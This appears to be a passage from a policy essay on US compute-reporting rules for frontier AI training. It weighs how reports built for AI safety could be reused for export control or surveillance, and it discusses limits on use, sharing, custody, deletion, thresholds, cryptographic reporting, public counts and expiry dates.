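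The earlier cost model shows why using one reporting system for two purposes can be good value. Suppose the system costs 100 to build and 2 more for each purpose, and is worth 70 for AI safety and 60 for export control. Neither purpose alone justifies building it, but together they are worth 130 and cost 104. If Congress declared both purposes at the start, it could weigh them openly, and companies would know what they were agreeing to.

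A system with several purposes may also be easier to pass. The Remote Access Security Act, an export-control bill, passed the House easily. By contrast, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks of AI that automates AI research prove unlikely. It also advises against creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

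The weakness of this argument is that using the reports for one purpose can make them less useful for another. If fear of an export case made developers cautious enough to halve the reports' value for safety, the two purposes together would be worth only 95, less than the system's cost of 104. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing the same identity checks and method of measuring compute to serve both purposes, while keeping safety test results from export officials.

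### The 2026 argument about surveillance

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposed deal in which the United States and China would register AI chips and could halt each other's data centres. Several critics said this would create a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the government already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies, and that most people hardly notice. It adds that banks already check ordinary payments, so people who accept that should not be alarmed by secure data centres.

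This is a good answer to claims that registering a few chip factories would change everyday life, but it is less reassuring about whether the data would be reused for other purposes. Medicine regulation includes state databases of patients' prescriptions, which other investigators could easily want, and bank reports are not a reassuring precedent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could adopt Plan A's monitoring without its promise that AI companies would not store some consumers' conversations. The essay calls that promise "completely detachable". One of the plan's authors replied that governments could also abandon the safeguards in rival plans, and that Plan A at least gives the public more information about AI.

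Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objected that Plan A's checks would catch a country breaking the deal but would not stop a government abusing its power at home. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the American government can already see inside data centres and can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act. The response may be right about these powers, but it overlooks the effort needed to use them. At present officials have to choose a company and demand its records, whereas a permanent system would supply the records before anyone had thought of a use for them.

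One practical test of any limit on compute reporting is how "detachable" it is, meaning how easily a later government could drop the limit and keep the reports.

### Limits on use, sharing and custody

A closed purpose clause would list the permitted uses of compute reports and forbid all others. It would avoid the broad wording that let officials use bank reports against new kinds of crime without asking Congress. The clause might allow officials to use compute reports only to find and prevent AI training that could cause mass deaths or a loss of human control. It should define danger by what a model can do, because an administration could otherwise call every Chinese model dangerous. Congress could still widen the clause in an emergency, as it lifted the census rule in 1942. The clause would reduce safety only slightly, though officials might have to ignore signs of smuggling that could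 have led them to a dangerous developer.

A ban on onward sharing is meant to prevent another database that hundreds of agencies can search. At BIS, it would achieve little unless it also covered export-control staff in the same bureau and protected the developer's own copy of each report. An administration could get around the ban by giving one official both safety and export-control duties, or by lending safety staff to an export investigation.

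This ban could seriously slow the response to a dangerous model. If tests showed that a model was alarmingly good at designing viruses, the regulator might need help from the FBI and disease specialists within hours. Congress could let the regulator share information about a named model if a judge approved, or immediately in an emergency if a judge reviewed the decision afterwards.

A separate custodian would deal with BIS's conflict of interest. States already provide something like this. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's reports go to its emergency office, which doesn't enforce export controls and whose director the president can't dismiss. But Congress could override the state laws, and a president could replace the head of a federal custodian or move the office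 back into BIS.

The custodian would probably need a central file of customer records. If each cloud company kept its own records, as gun dealers do, nobody could easily spot a customer who had split one training run among ten companies. Leaving the records with the companies would therefore make them harder to reuse, but it would also make evasion harder to catch.

### Deleting reports and collecting less

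Deletion dates address the build-up of old records that makes each new use easy. A later government could stop the deletions, but it could not recover records already deleted unless an agency had kept a copy. This makes deletion harder to undo than most other limits. Safety officials would lose very little if a developer's six-month plans were deleted a year after they expired. Customer records are more difficult, because investigators might need several years of them to find out who trained a model that later proved dangerous. Congress could exempt records in open investigations if someone outside the agency checked that it was not keeping investigations open to avoid deleting records.

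A rising threshold would keep small users out of the reports, which would make the reports less attractive to police. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, though the number in any year could range from 6 to 35.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run could also miss many capable models, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute. Suppose the largest run uses 10^26 operations today and grows fourfold each year, while the compute needed for a given ability halves each year. In two years the largest run would use 1.6 × 10^27 operations, and the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^26. A developer could then match today's best model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold, and would not have to report it.

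A rising threshold is acceptable if the main worry is losing control of the most advanced models, because those models would stay above it. But it could miss models that help amateurs make a biological weapon, an ability that stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold when tests show that a model has matched earlier ones with less compute. In practice this could mean lowering it and covering more users. A regulator with the power to revise the threshold could also remove the limit it places on reporting without asking the legislature.

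Cryptographic reporting would let officials check compliance with a compute limit without seeing the underlying records. In one design, a secure processor beside each chip would count the chip's operations and produce a signed receipt. Software would add up the receipts for a whole training run, and the regulator would learn only whether the run had stayed within the limit. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such a report might contain "just a single bit of information". A tax inspector could do very little with a yes or no, so the report would be hard to reuse for other purposes.

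Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the secure processors to need several years of research. IFP, a think tank, wants government and industry to work together on a fully verifiable data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that better engineering alone can't settle the conflict between monitoring and privacy. A later government could order a software update that made the processors report more, which is close to what Vipra fears. Checking only whether a model stayed within the limit would also miss a small but dangerous biological model.

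A regulator could collect only the total compute that American developers used each quarter. This would need no new hardware and would help the regulator follow the industry's growth. But the total would not show which developer was training a dangerous model, so aggregate reports can't replace individual ones. A later government could also demand the individual figures, since the companies would still have them.

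### Public counts and expiry dates

Secrecy keeps people from noticing new uses, so the custodian could publish how often each agency searches the reports, for what purpose and with what result. FinCEN could not fully do this for bank reports, because it doesn't track how agencies use the data they download. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing who is behind an AI agent in China, recommends publishing the total number of traces, appointing an independent overseer and setting regular expiry dates. It describes strong supervision by judges as the decisive protection.

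A government could weaken the counts by labelling every awkward search "national security". Publishing the counts would hardly make detection harder, although a count of one might warn a developer that it was under investigation. Publishing them a year late would mostly solve that problem.

An expiry date would make it easier to end a use that officials have already started. Supporters would have to win a new vote to continue it, instead of opponents having to pass a law against the president's wishes to stop it. But Congress can renew a law without much thought, as it did with the Defense Production Act. If it failed to renew compute reporting in time, officials could stop receiving reports on a dangerous training run halfway through.

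Congress could reduce both problems by keeping the basic safety duty in force and having each additional use expire after two years unless Congress renews it in a separate vote. Officials would then have to defend each use on its results, which the public counts would show.
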